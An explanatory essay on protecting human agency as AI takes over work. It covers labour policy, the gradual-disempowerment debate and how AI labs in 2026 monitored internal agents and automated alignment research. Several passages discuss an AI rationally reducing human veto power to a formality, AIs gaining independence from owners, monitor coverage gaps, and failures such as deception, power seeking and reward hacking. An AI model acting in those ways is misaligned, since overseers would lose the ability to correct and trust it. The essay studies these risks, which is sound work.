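# Technical oversight and labour policy as ways to keep humans in charge of an AI-driven economy

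## Human agency in an economy, and two ways to protect it

Human agency in an economy consists of people's income from work, their authority over decisions, their ability to correct or refuse what a system does, and the leverage they have because they are needed. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects all four as companies give it work that employees used to do. Researchers, legislators and unions have proposed two broad ways to keep people in charge. Technical oversight covers the methods people use to check, steer, correct or stop AI systems. Labour policy covers the rules and spending that affect hiring, dismissal, pay, bargaining, training and income support.

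An invented example helps distinguish the parts of agency. A car insurer employs forty claims adjusters, who read each claim, look at the photographs, check the policy and decide what the company should pay. The insurer then brings in AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agents read the file, estimate the damage and draft a decision, and they pay small claims on their own. Management keeps all forty adjusters on full salary and asks them to approve the larger claims.

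The adjusters' income has not changed, but they have less authority because head office now writes instructions for the agents on matters the adjusters used to judge themselves, such as how much to doubt a claimant or when to offer less than the garage's estimate. Whether they can still correct the system depends on details that no job description mentions. An adjuster who has ninety seconds for each file, and whose manager counts every rejection as a delay, can refuse a decision in principle but will rarely do it. The adjusters have also lost leverage. A week's strike would once have stopped the insurer from paying anybody, and both sides knew this when they discussed wages, but most claims would now go through anyway.

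So a person can keep their income after losing authority. A person can also sign every decision and still have no leverage. If a regulator insists on a human signature, the insurer needs one, but any of the forty can supply it. Conversely, a specialist who alone understands how the office detects fraud may have a great deal of leverage without any formal authority, since the company cannot build a good agent without her.

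Real firms show the same pattern. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a study in which Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, held 66 interviews at 58 American firms. All the firms were Anthropic's customers and the sample was not random, so the interviews offer examples, not reliable rates. Automation ordered from above often stalled because it needed experts who had little wish to build their own replacements; one interviewee compared it to digging one's own grave. This gave the experts leverage, though perhaps only until somebody finished the system. Refusing to use AI could also put a worker's job at risk, and five firms had dismissed people for it.

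Unlike the other parts of agency, nobody grants leverage. An employer can withdraw a salary or a veto, but it needs someone's work for as long as no substitute exists. Leverage also helps people get and keep the other parts, because those whom a company needs can bargain for pay and a say in decisions. Some researchers therefore worry about gradual disempowerment, a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people.

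### What each route acts on

Technical oversight checks and controls how the AI system behaves. In the claims office, engineers would run the agents on several thousand old claims before launch and compare the results with the adjusters' decisions. They would monitor live payments for odd patterns, hold any payment above a set sum until a person approves it (called a human in the loop), and give someone a way to switch the agents off. Much of this work is meant to improve alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what people want it to pursue. With good oversight, the insurer would notice if the agents began rejecting valid claims from one district. But these checks don't determine how many adjusters the insurer employs, and it might run all of them with a staff of five.

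Labour policy affects the employer's choices and the worker's position. A dismissal law can require the insurer to give notice or reasons. A union contract can bar it from replacing adjusters for some years, and a tax can make replacing them more expensive. Income support can let an adjuster turn down offers they would otherwise have to accept. These rules don't change the agents' code, so an insurer could obey all of them while its agents misread half the photographs.

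The two routes meet in laws that require a person to review automated decisions. Such laws use the state's power over employers to put a check on the system. Whether the check works depends on what the reviewer sees, how long she has, and whether her refusal stops the payment. It also matters who the reviewer is. Oversight preserves someone's ability to correct an AI system, but inside a company, management chooses that person and may appoint an engineer at head office rather than any of the forty adjusters.

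### Direct and social alignment

Suppose the insurer's owner goes further and orders an AI system to replace the claims staff within a year, as cheaply as the law allows. The system studies the adjusters' work, sets up agents to do it, transfers the files and drafts the dismissal notices. By most engineering standards this is a success, because the system makes no errors, hides nothing from the owner and would stop at once if he told it to.

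*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct from social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to other parties. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. The owner's system is directly aligned, but whether it is socially aligned depends on how it affects people who had no part in the order, above all the forty adjusters, and adjusters at other firms who now compete with them for fewer posts.

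Better engineering helps with direct alignment because the operator wants the failures fixed. Korinek and Balwit divide the task into working out the goal, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to turn it into the right actions. A mistake at any step gives the operator something he did not want. In one of their examples, a developer named Ted leaves race out of the data for a program that screens job applicants, but the program still infers it from names, addresses and schools. Ted wanted an unbiased program, so a technical fix would help him. In a contrasting example, Mark's recommendation system keeps users engaged on a social network but also increases political polarisation. Mark keeps using it after he finds out, and engineers have no fault to fix because the system does what he wants.

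In Mark's case, one party's goals conflict with the group's. Korinek and Balwit accept that direct alignment would be enough if society itself ran the system, or if the operator were a perfect altruist who correctly understood everyone else's preferences. Otherwise, the harm to others is an externality, an effect on people who have not agreed to it and whom the beneficiary does not compensate. They count job loss as an externality because AI that displaces workers without creating enough new jobs lowers demand for labour and therefore wages. Progress on direct alignment alone could thus make matters worse for the adjusters, since an unreliable system would have forced the owner to keep some of them.

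Korinek and Balwit do not conclude that replacing workers is always wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that replacing the adjusters saves the insurer 3 million dollars a year and leaves the adjusters 2 million a year worse off in total, after they find what other work they can. One standard adds up everyone's consumption and ignores who gets it. By that standard, society gains 1 million and the system should go ahead. Another standard, named after the philosopher John Rawls, considers only the worst-off person, so the change fails if that person is a dismissed adjuster. Taxing the insurer 2 million and paying the money to the adjusters would satisfy both standards, because it leaves a gain of 1 million and makes nobody poorer. Korinek and Balwit favour this kind of remedy over a ban. They write that a society that wants an equitable distribution of income could tax excessive automation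 and pass the revenue to workers who lose their jobs.

Someone still has to choose the standard. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method can turn many people's preferences into one complete and consistent ranking unless a single person dictates it. They therefore ask only that a socially aligned system respect the choices on which a society broadly agrees. They suggest that nearly everyone may agree that nobody should develop a superhuman AI that displaces all human labour without first making sure that people have the means to live. No such agreement exists on the dismissal of forty adjusters. Legislatures, courts and unions have to settle that question, and an engineer who tried to settle it in code would be imposing a private view.

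Technical work still has a role in this scheme, because once a legislature has set a norm, engineers can build it into AI systems and test for it. Korinek and Balwit want society to impose some norms directly on AI systems as well as on the companies that run them, and they note that bias in lending is easier to establish in an algorithm than in the decisions of individual loan officers. Their account is weaker on human agency, because it offers displaced workers only money, as compensation from developers and, if human labour becomes redundant, some new source of income. In the example, the 2 million restores the adjusters' income but gives them back no authority or power to correct the agents, and it leaves them dependent on a legislature that could repeal the tax.

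### How far AI has entered work by late 2026

The broadest official measure for the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. From 19 October to 1 November 2026, 24.2% said yes, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. About a year earlier the share was 17.3%, according to Census data charted by the consultancy Kent Applied (*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 2026).

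Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, documents two wording changes that complicate the series. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", so the older, much lower figures are not comparable with current ones. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence", because President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that name for AI. In the first round with the new name, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, and the share answering yes fell 0.4 points from 24.6%. IBTimes UK cautions that nobody has established that the new name caused the uncertainty, but such a small fall in that round is weak evidence that firms are giving up AI.

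A count of firms also gives a two-person shop the same weight as a bank. In Willison's averages to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 23.3% of those with one to four. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, and 32% when they weighted firms by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share reached 50% to 60%. Yet most of the adopters in the paper, 57%, used AI in three business functions or fewer. The invented office, which has given its whole core task to agents, would be well ahead of the typical adopter.

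The national employment totals show no large displacement. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, and the unemployment rate was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year before, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). One flat month means little, and employers had added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October, far more than in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). AI created some of those jobs, because building data centres requires workers in construction and manufacturing. The low unemployment rate makes the labour market look somewhat stronger than it is, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The labour force was about 1.04 million smaller than a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November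 as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026).

Most firms report that AI has had no effect on their staff numbers. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not changed their employment over the previous six months, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment over the past three years. The executives predicted that AI would cut employment by 0.7% on average over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%.

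Other evidence is less reassuring. In a British Standards Institute survey of 1,287 business leaders in nine countries, 54% said that AI was helping to reduce headcount, according to ITPro's *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent*, though this doesn't show how many jobs were lost. The Anthropic interviews suggest a better reason to be cautious about the totals. Only two of the 58 firms had eliminated a role and laid someone off, but two thirds said that they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, and nine had cut back on contractors, as Qubit reports. Jobs that are never advertised don't appear in layoff statistics, and their loss affects people outside the firm, including young applicants.

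Some forecasters expect far greater job losses. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could take half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, according to Boston 25 News' *Most workers say getting good work from AI takes as much effort* (2026). The analyst firm Gartner, by contrast, predicts a net gain of 1.7 million jobs worldwide, ITPro notes. The 2026 totals do not support Amodei's prediction, but they cannot yet refute it because his range extends to 2030.

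Governments, unions and AI companies are therefore choosing their measures before anyone knows how much work AI will take over. A promise of two years' pay would protect the income of the forty adjusters but would not help the people the insurer would otherwise have hired in the third year. A right to overrule the agents would protect claimants as well as staff, but only as long as the adjusters still know how to judge a claim. Any measure on either route therefore has to be judged by which parts of agency it protects, for whom, and for how long.

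## The dispute over whether aligned AI would keep humans in control

People have leverage because others need their work, and AI could remove that need while obeying every order. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose power this way, and that the loss could become permanent. Their argument does not require AI to revolt, whereas most earlier research on catastrophic AI risk considered deliberate misuse or AI systems that deceive their makers and then seize power. Critics reply that owners and officials with obedient AI systems would use them to stay in charge.

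### Why being needed protects people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. The institutions also depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence the more important protection, and write that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

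People spend their wages, which gives firms a reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of American national output and the labour share, the part of national income that pays for human work, at around 60%. The forty adjusters in the invented insurance office spend their salaries on food and rent, so shops and builders have a reason to serve them. If the insurer spends that money on computing instead, those businesses have less reason to serve the adjusters.

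Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that needs skilled taxpayers has a reason to run schools, and even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can therefore act with less regard for their citizens. AI could put many more governments in this position if it produced most of the taxable income and took over policing and defence. Culture has also depended on people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on their paper, particularly praises the argument that ideas could spread widely only if they left people productive enough to survive, and that this constraint would lapse once AI made human labour obsolete.

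Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a closely related argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays whose name refers to the "resource curse" of badly governed oil states. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which became part of the series in modified form, makes the core claim that once AI replaces labour, production depends more on factories, data centres and money and less on people, so society has less incentive to care about people. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) The essay also predicts that AI will entrench whoever already holds power. Kulveit and colleagues consider the further possibility that the powerful eventually lose control too.

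They expect competition to bring this about through steps that may each be sensible for whoever takes them. A firm can copy an AI worker for the price of computing, run it day and night, and avoid the payroll taxes and safety rules that apply to human staff. A firm that insists on checking every choice of supplier or investment falls behind rivals that let AI decide. Students and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which gives firms another reason to automate. Governments could intervene, but firms that profit from automation can spend part of the profit on lobbying, and each country fears falling behind the others.

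Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people keep or even increase their wealth, but their share of economic influence shrinks. If a household's income doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, the household would live better, but its share of the economy would fall to a tenth of what it was. In the absolute kind, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials, or because firms no longer find it worthwhile to produce what people need. Kulveit and colleagues also sketch one possible path in which wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Good wages in the early years would therefore not be evidence against the theory, which makes it hard to test in time to act on it.

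"Gradual Disempowerment" states that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to keep humans in control, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of that control. It proposes rules that require human oversight, limits on what AI may own, and taxes on AI revenue. It says these measures will probably be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it.

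Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, endorses the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and doubts that mandatory oversight would achieve much, because reviewers who know that the AI judges better than they do, and that they may lose their jobs for slowing it down, have little reason to object. He disagrees with the paper about taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think that citizens have a say partly because the state relies on their taxes, and that even redistribution would leave people dependent on the state. Mowshowitz thinks that ordinary people already have little say, and that their real protection is their ability to strike, rebel or stop turning up for work.

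### Why owners might keep control

The paper received long replies on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI-safety researchers. A commenter on the forum's copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* names Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger as sceptics who consider gradual disempowerment a problem but not an existential threat by itself.

The fullest reply on the forum relies on self-interest alone. If an AI system faithfully serves the insurer's owner, he can ask it whether letting agents run the whole company would leave him powerless, and choose another plan if it would. He doesn't need his competitors to agree to do the same. Shareholders, board members and politicians also want to keep their power, and they can vote down changes that threaten it. If a few companies escaped human control, courts and the rest of the economy could contain them. The sceptic who made this case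 expects AI to make most business decisions and sees no harm in that, as long as people still decide how to spend the profits.

Two works help to separate delegation from loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity can keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing the practical ability to set objectives, challenge decisions and change the rules, with no realistic way to regain it. By that definition, an insurance company owner who has not read a claim file in ten years but could replace his AI agents tomorrow is not disempowered.

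However, it may be hard to know whether he could replace them. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes corporate boards that try to change direction against the advice of their AI systems and see their share prices plummet, because the AI had the better strategy. Such a board keeps its legal power but loses heavily by using it, and loses more as the AI's judgement improves.

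The sceptic's reply also assumes that AI serves individual people. One of the paper's authors objected that organisations develop and deploy most AI and would align it with their own aims. Chief executives and prime ministers already spend much of their effort meeting the demands of the institutions they lead. If AI serves institutions, everyone depends on how well those institutions serve people, which the author thinks is much less than it appears. The sceptic agreed that aligning every AI system with some organisation's mission would be dangerous, but expected people to be too shrewd to allow it. The two sides partly disagree about who the operator would be, a question that Korinek and Balwit's idea of direct alignment leaves open.

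Good advice helps only those who ask for it and act on it. One participant pointed out that Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, and they would have warned him against them, but he either did not ask or did not listen. Another compared the problem to climate change, on which governments have detailed scientific advice and still do too little. A defender of the sceptical view answered that some people would listen to their AI advisers and keep their influence, so humanity would suffer a one-time, partial loss of control rather than lose all of it. Mowshowitz also sees some hope in asking an aligned AI how to prevent disempowerment, but only as a fallback, since people might take irreversible steps before they ask.

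A second sceptic asked how shareholders, who profit today from the companies they own, would lose their purchasing power. The sceptic also asked why, if people were starving while the economy built golden statues to AI, no politician would win an election by promising to stop it. This sceptic expected power to concentrate among a few humans, provided that AI remains honest enough to police, no powerful society gives it strong property rights, and no war breaks out that could destroy humanity. One of the paper's authors largely accepted these conditions but predicted that AI would gain decision-making power in practice without any legal rights, because competition would reward those who granted it that power. That answer explains how owners might lose track of what their companies do, but not how they would lose the profits.

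### Two models of a race

A defender of the paper tried to capture the basic dynamic in a simple model. Two teams, A and B, each consist of people and AI, with the people in charge at the start. The people in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in B ask for the same thing, on condition that they are sure to stay in charge. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. The defender predicted that A would survive but its people would no longer be in charge.

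The prediction assumes that the winner takes all, which makes even a tiny handicap fatal. It also assumes that keeping humans in charge reduces a team's power, and the conclusion holds in the long run only if that loss recurs. In a hypothetical case where the weaker team survives and B's condition reduces its power relative to A by 1% every week, B has 0.99⁵², or about 59%, of A's power after a year, and 0.99⁵²⁰, or about 0.5%, after ten years. If B loses 1% only once, it stays at 99%.

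The sceptic asked why both teams could not survive, and suggested a different race between two AI companies. The people at A are content for AI systems descended from theirs to hold power, while the people at B want to control as many resources as possible themselves. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. A small handicap then slightly lowers B's chance of winning but no longer decides the outcome.

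If engineers have solved alignment, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does, while letting B's people decide how to use what it gains and using a tiny fraction of resources to keep them alive. B's handicap is therefore close to zero, and it wins whenever its lead is positive. That covers three of the six months in the range, so its chance of winning is 1/2.

If engineers have not solved alignment, B stops for a month to work on safety while A carries on. B then finishes first only if it began more than one month ahead. Leads of one to three months cover two of the six months in the range of possible leads, so B's chance of finishing first falls to 1/3. The sceptic gave the month of safety work a 50% chance of success, so the probability that B's people finish first and in control is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. There is also a 1/6 chance that B finishes first with AI that its people do not control,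 and a 2/3 chance that A wins.

A fall from 1/2 to 1/6 is a severe loss, and the sceptic did not deny it. But in this model the loss comes from unsolved alignment and from a rival that does not care about control, whereas gradual disempowerment is supposed to happen even when AI obeys. If the people at A also cared about keeping control, both companies would have a reason to agree on a delay, although they might not manage to.

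Much then depends on whether one month of safety work is enough. The sceptic thought that a single period of safety work could enable B's AI systems to help keep their successors aligned. The defender expected the trade-off between safety and performance to persist, because even a perfectly aligned system needs time-consuming checks before anyone can responsibly trust it, and those who skip the checks move faster. In the sceptic's own model, if every new generation of AI required another month of safety work that A skipped, B's chance of finishing first would be 1/3 after the first delay, 1/6 after the second and zero after the third. Neither side offered measurements of how much safety work will slow development over several generations of AI.

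Both models also assume that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies the same assumption, sometimes stated and sometimes implied, in accounts that propose gradual disempowerment. If progress stalled while people still did some important work better than machines, those people would keep some leverage regardless of how the race had gone.

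People might lose control even without competition between AI systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's power to override an AI system as a disadvantage to that system, whatever its goal. On this analysis, a single AI system that has to protect human welfare, with no rivals, could rationally reduce people's authority to a formality. People whose system won a race between AI systems could therefore still lose control. A sceptic might answer that a system that makes its owners' veto ineffective is not aligned with them, so the case shows that alignment failed, not that it is insufficient. That seems fair, but it sets a demanding standard, because engineers who tested only whether the system looked after people's welfare would miss the failure.

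None of these models has an agreed way to measure disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines disempowerment, even for the narrower case of military AI. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to tell AI that strengthens people from AI that displaces their influence.

### Two firms with the same budget

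Another participant in the LessWrong discussion used a payroll example to argue that AI would displace human workers. Firm A employs one person for $5,000 a month and five AI workers for $1,000 each. Firm B spends the same $10,000 on ten AI workers. If every worker, human or AI, produces one unit a month, A produces six units at about $1,667 each and B produces ten at $1,000 each. Investors prefer B, which can cut its prices, buy more AI workers and eventually drive A into bankruptcy. The person at A keeps her job only if she produces as much as five AI workers or accepts a fifth of her pay.

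For jobs, the example is convincing as long as AI can do everything the adjuster does, and aligning the AI with A's owner would not save her job. But *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous agents. The adjuster might first lose her job to a colleague who uses an AI assistant to handle five people's files.

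The example provides much less evidence about control. Its investors are people, and nothing in the figures implies that they would lose their shares. Firm B could also hire a human supervisor. A monthly salary of $5,000 would raise its costs by half if it had ten AI workers, but by only 0.05% if it had ten thousand, costing $10 million a month. A large firm could therefore pay a few people at the top with little competitive disadvantage.

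Delay could be a much greater disadvantage. The defender who proposed the two-team model argued that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to decide will not survive. The effect of the delay depends on which decisions are left to people. A supervisor who sets the firm's goals once a year slows it very little, but one who must approve every payment holds up all of them. Competition would therefore threaten detailed authority, such as the adjusters used to have, more than the owner's general say over the firm's purpose.

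The sceptic conceded that everyone might soon be out of work, apart from those in government posts, job programmes and occupations that regulation protects, but argued only that, if alignment were solved, some humans could keep control and cheaply support the rest. The sceptic put the cost of feeding everybody at around 1% of world output, and expected that share to fall as AI enlarged the economy. The participant with the two firms answered that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would cost nearer 100% of today's output. On that estimate, today's standard of living for everyone would take 10% of an economy ten times as large, or 1% of one a hundred times as large. If growth were fast enough, the people in control could probably afford to support everyone else, but they would still have to choose to do so.

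The sceptic admitted that a typical person should not find this reassuring. The participant who described the two firms worried that one to three people might end up with all the power, and doubted that the arrangement would last, because a country that spent heavily on supporting its people might lose ground to one that spent everything on power. Both sides accept that most people could lose their income from work, and with it the leverage of being needed, but they disagree about whether any human would remain in control.

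### Capital ownership as a safeguard

People who cannot sell their work might live on what they own, as many retirees do. If AI makes the economy grow, the returns on property and shares should grow as well. Some participants on LessWrong added the "strategy-stealing assumption" that an aligned AI could do for its owner whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain wealth and influence, so owners should roughly keep their share.

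Supporters of the idea recognise an exception for saving. If unaligned AI held 1% of all resources and invested everything, while humans held 99% and invested a tenth of theirs, the AI would account for about 9% of investment (1 out of 10.9). They regard this as a one-time loss that does not grow without limit.

Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, offers the European landed aristocracy as a counterexample. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners had most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new industries needed money for factories, railways and canals. But the landowners lost their dominant position within one or two centuries, often without violence. Much of the new wealth came from factories and firms that did not yet exist, and many founders started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so there was little for outsiders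 to buy. Industrialists also kept some of the value they created on the landowners' land, because they knew what a factory would earn there and the landowners knew only what a field would yield.

If existing owners start with the whole economy and lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they hold 0.99ⁿ of it after n rounds, which is 37% after a hundred rounds and 10% after about 230. Millidge thinks that incumbents in real economies probably capture less than half of new value. If owners lost half their share in each round, they would hold less than 1% after seven rounds. They could still become much richer. If the economy grew tenfold over a hundred rounds with a 1% loss in each, their 37% share would be worth 3.7 times as much as the whole original economy. Millidge expects living standards to rise while human control declines, much as in the relative disempowerment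 that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The analogy has a weakness, because the aristocrats lost their share to other people, such as mill owners, and humanity as a whole lost nothing. For humans to lose their collective share, AI systems would have to come to own it, which a legislature could forbid. Millidge sees little direct commercial reason to build fully independent agents, and his remedy is to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. Mowshowitz is less hopeful. He criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for assuming, as Mowshowitz reads him, that people will own and control every AI. He expects many people to make AI systems independent on purpose, because a system that doesn't have to wait for its owner will do better. A participant on LessWrong noted that an AI could also operate through a person willing to lend it a bank account. A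 ban on AI property would have to be enforced against people who profit from breaking it.

Even secure ownership gives most people little control. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and have more reason to concentrate on it. In Millidge's view, people who save through a pension fund have no control at all over the companies it invests in, because a long chain of intermediaries separates them. Many people also own very little. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* examines the argument that existing inequality would become permanent if AI advisers earned the same return for everyone and nobody could rise through work. An adjuster with $20,000 in savings and an owner with $200 million would both grow richer, but the owner would always have ten thousand times as much. Ownership can replace income from work for people with enough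 capital, but it does not make anyone need them.

### AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates, systems that would advocate for people's interests and keep pace with AI-driven competition. The sceptics rely on something similar when they expect everyone to have a faithful AI representative. Delegates are attractive because an adjuster could afford one, though she can't pay lawyers and lobbyists to read every draft rule as a large insurer can. Her delegate could read her contract, explain how a proposed change would affect her, and work out a common position with the delegates of the other thirty-nine.

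Someone relying on an AI delegate would need to know whom it serves. One of the paper's authors argued on LessWrong that present AI systems are not aligned with individual users, and that nobody is seriously trying to make them so. The author imagined an assistant that politely tells its user that people are losing their influence and that only a massive reform of government would help. The assistant then explains that it can't advise on such a reform because its overseers are allied with the government, and offers mental health advice instead.

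Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes mandatory interoperability, a law requiring AI developers to give outside firms deep access to their models. This access would include the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the tools for further training. Rival providers could then adapt the same model to different users, and users who distrusted one provider could choose another. Publishing the weights would create security risks, so the law would not require it. Competition among providers could make the AI systems that act for users more loyal to them, but a legislature would have to impose interoperability on developers.

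Loyal AI delegates might also fail to agree with one another, however intelligent they are. A participant in a related discussion imagined several states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might instead compete to make binding threats first, or the weaker side might refuse a complicated deal for fear that it would lose its power later anyway.

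An AI delegate can argue well for an insurance adjuster, but it can't make the insurer need her work. Once AI agents handle every claim, forty adjusters with excellent delegates would have only their votes, savings and legal rights to bargain with. The delegates would achieve more while the insurer still depended on the adjusters, because they could use that dependence to negotiate rights that would last after it ended.

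## AI laboratories in 2026: human oversight while AI does more of the research

Obedient AI leaves people in charge only if they can still stop it when it does most of the work. The companies that develop AI are a good place to test whether they can, because in 2026 these companies gave AI a growing part of their own research. Technical oversight should also be more likely to protect human agency there than in other workplaces, since the companies can alter the systems they use and employ specialists in overseeing them.

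### How much of the research AI does

By August 2026 Anthropic's AI model, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026). The rating uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, which runs from automation level 0 (AL0), where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI completes most of the task. In the invented claims office, an adjuster at AL3 would tell the agent which documents to read and check each step, while at AL4 she would ask it to settle the file and then inspect the result herself.

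More than 90% of Anthropic's research work had reached AL3 or higher, and about two thirds of the total was still done under close human direction. Anthropic states that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at AL5 would find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

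Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so Claude helped to assess its own contribution. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The exact percentage is therefore less reliable than the upward trend, which figures from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also support.

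OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the 3.1 figure counts work handed to agents and doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

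The agents still needed a good deal of human direction. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. In the four-to-eight-hour group, more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The figure excludes failed tasks and doesn't distinguish a one-line correction from an intervention that saved the task. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of what the agents wrote. People still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

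Some staff nevertheless became less necessary to their colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting. One team ended its sessions and moved to other work.

### AI also does most of the monitoring

In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor examines every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reads the agents' transcripts afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and sends about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

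According to Business Today, one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so the agents must produce between 50 and 100 million a week. People see about fifty of these through this channel, or one in every one to two million. That could be enough if the filter picks the right ones, but reviewers who read only what it selects cannot tell how much it misses. Researchers also check their own agents' output, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

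In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the portion used by AI-driven research. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted computing as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Some safety research also needs more human time than computing.

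### When agents do the alignment research

AI has begun to take over the research that oversight depends on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could train misbehaviour out of other AI models. Two of the three authors worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

They chose ten failures for which public tests, called benchmarks, already exist:

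- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, or obeying a harmful request in disguise
- prompt injection, or following instructions hidden in material the model reads
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
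- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before testing it. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored the outcome. AI monitors read the code to check that the agents had not used the test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

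The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that a method closes. If training raises a model from 40% to 70%, the method closes 30 of the 60 missing percentage points and scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the corresponding root. A method that scores 0.8 on two benchmarks and zero on a third has an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of zero, so agents had to improve on every benchmark. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

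For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original.

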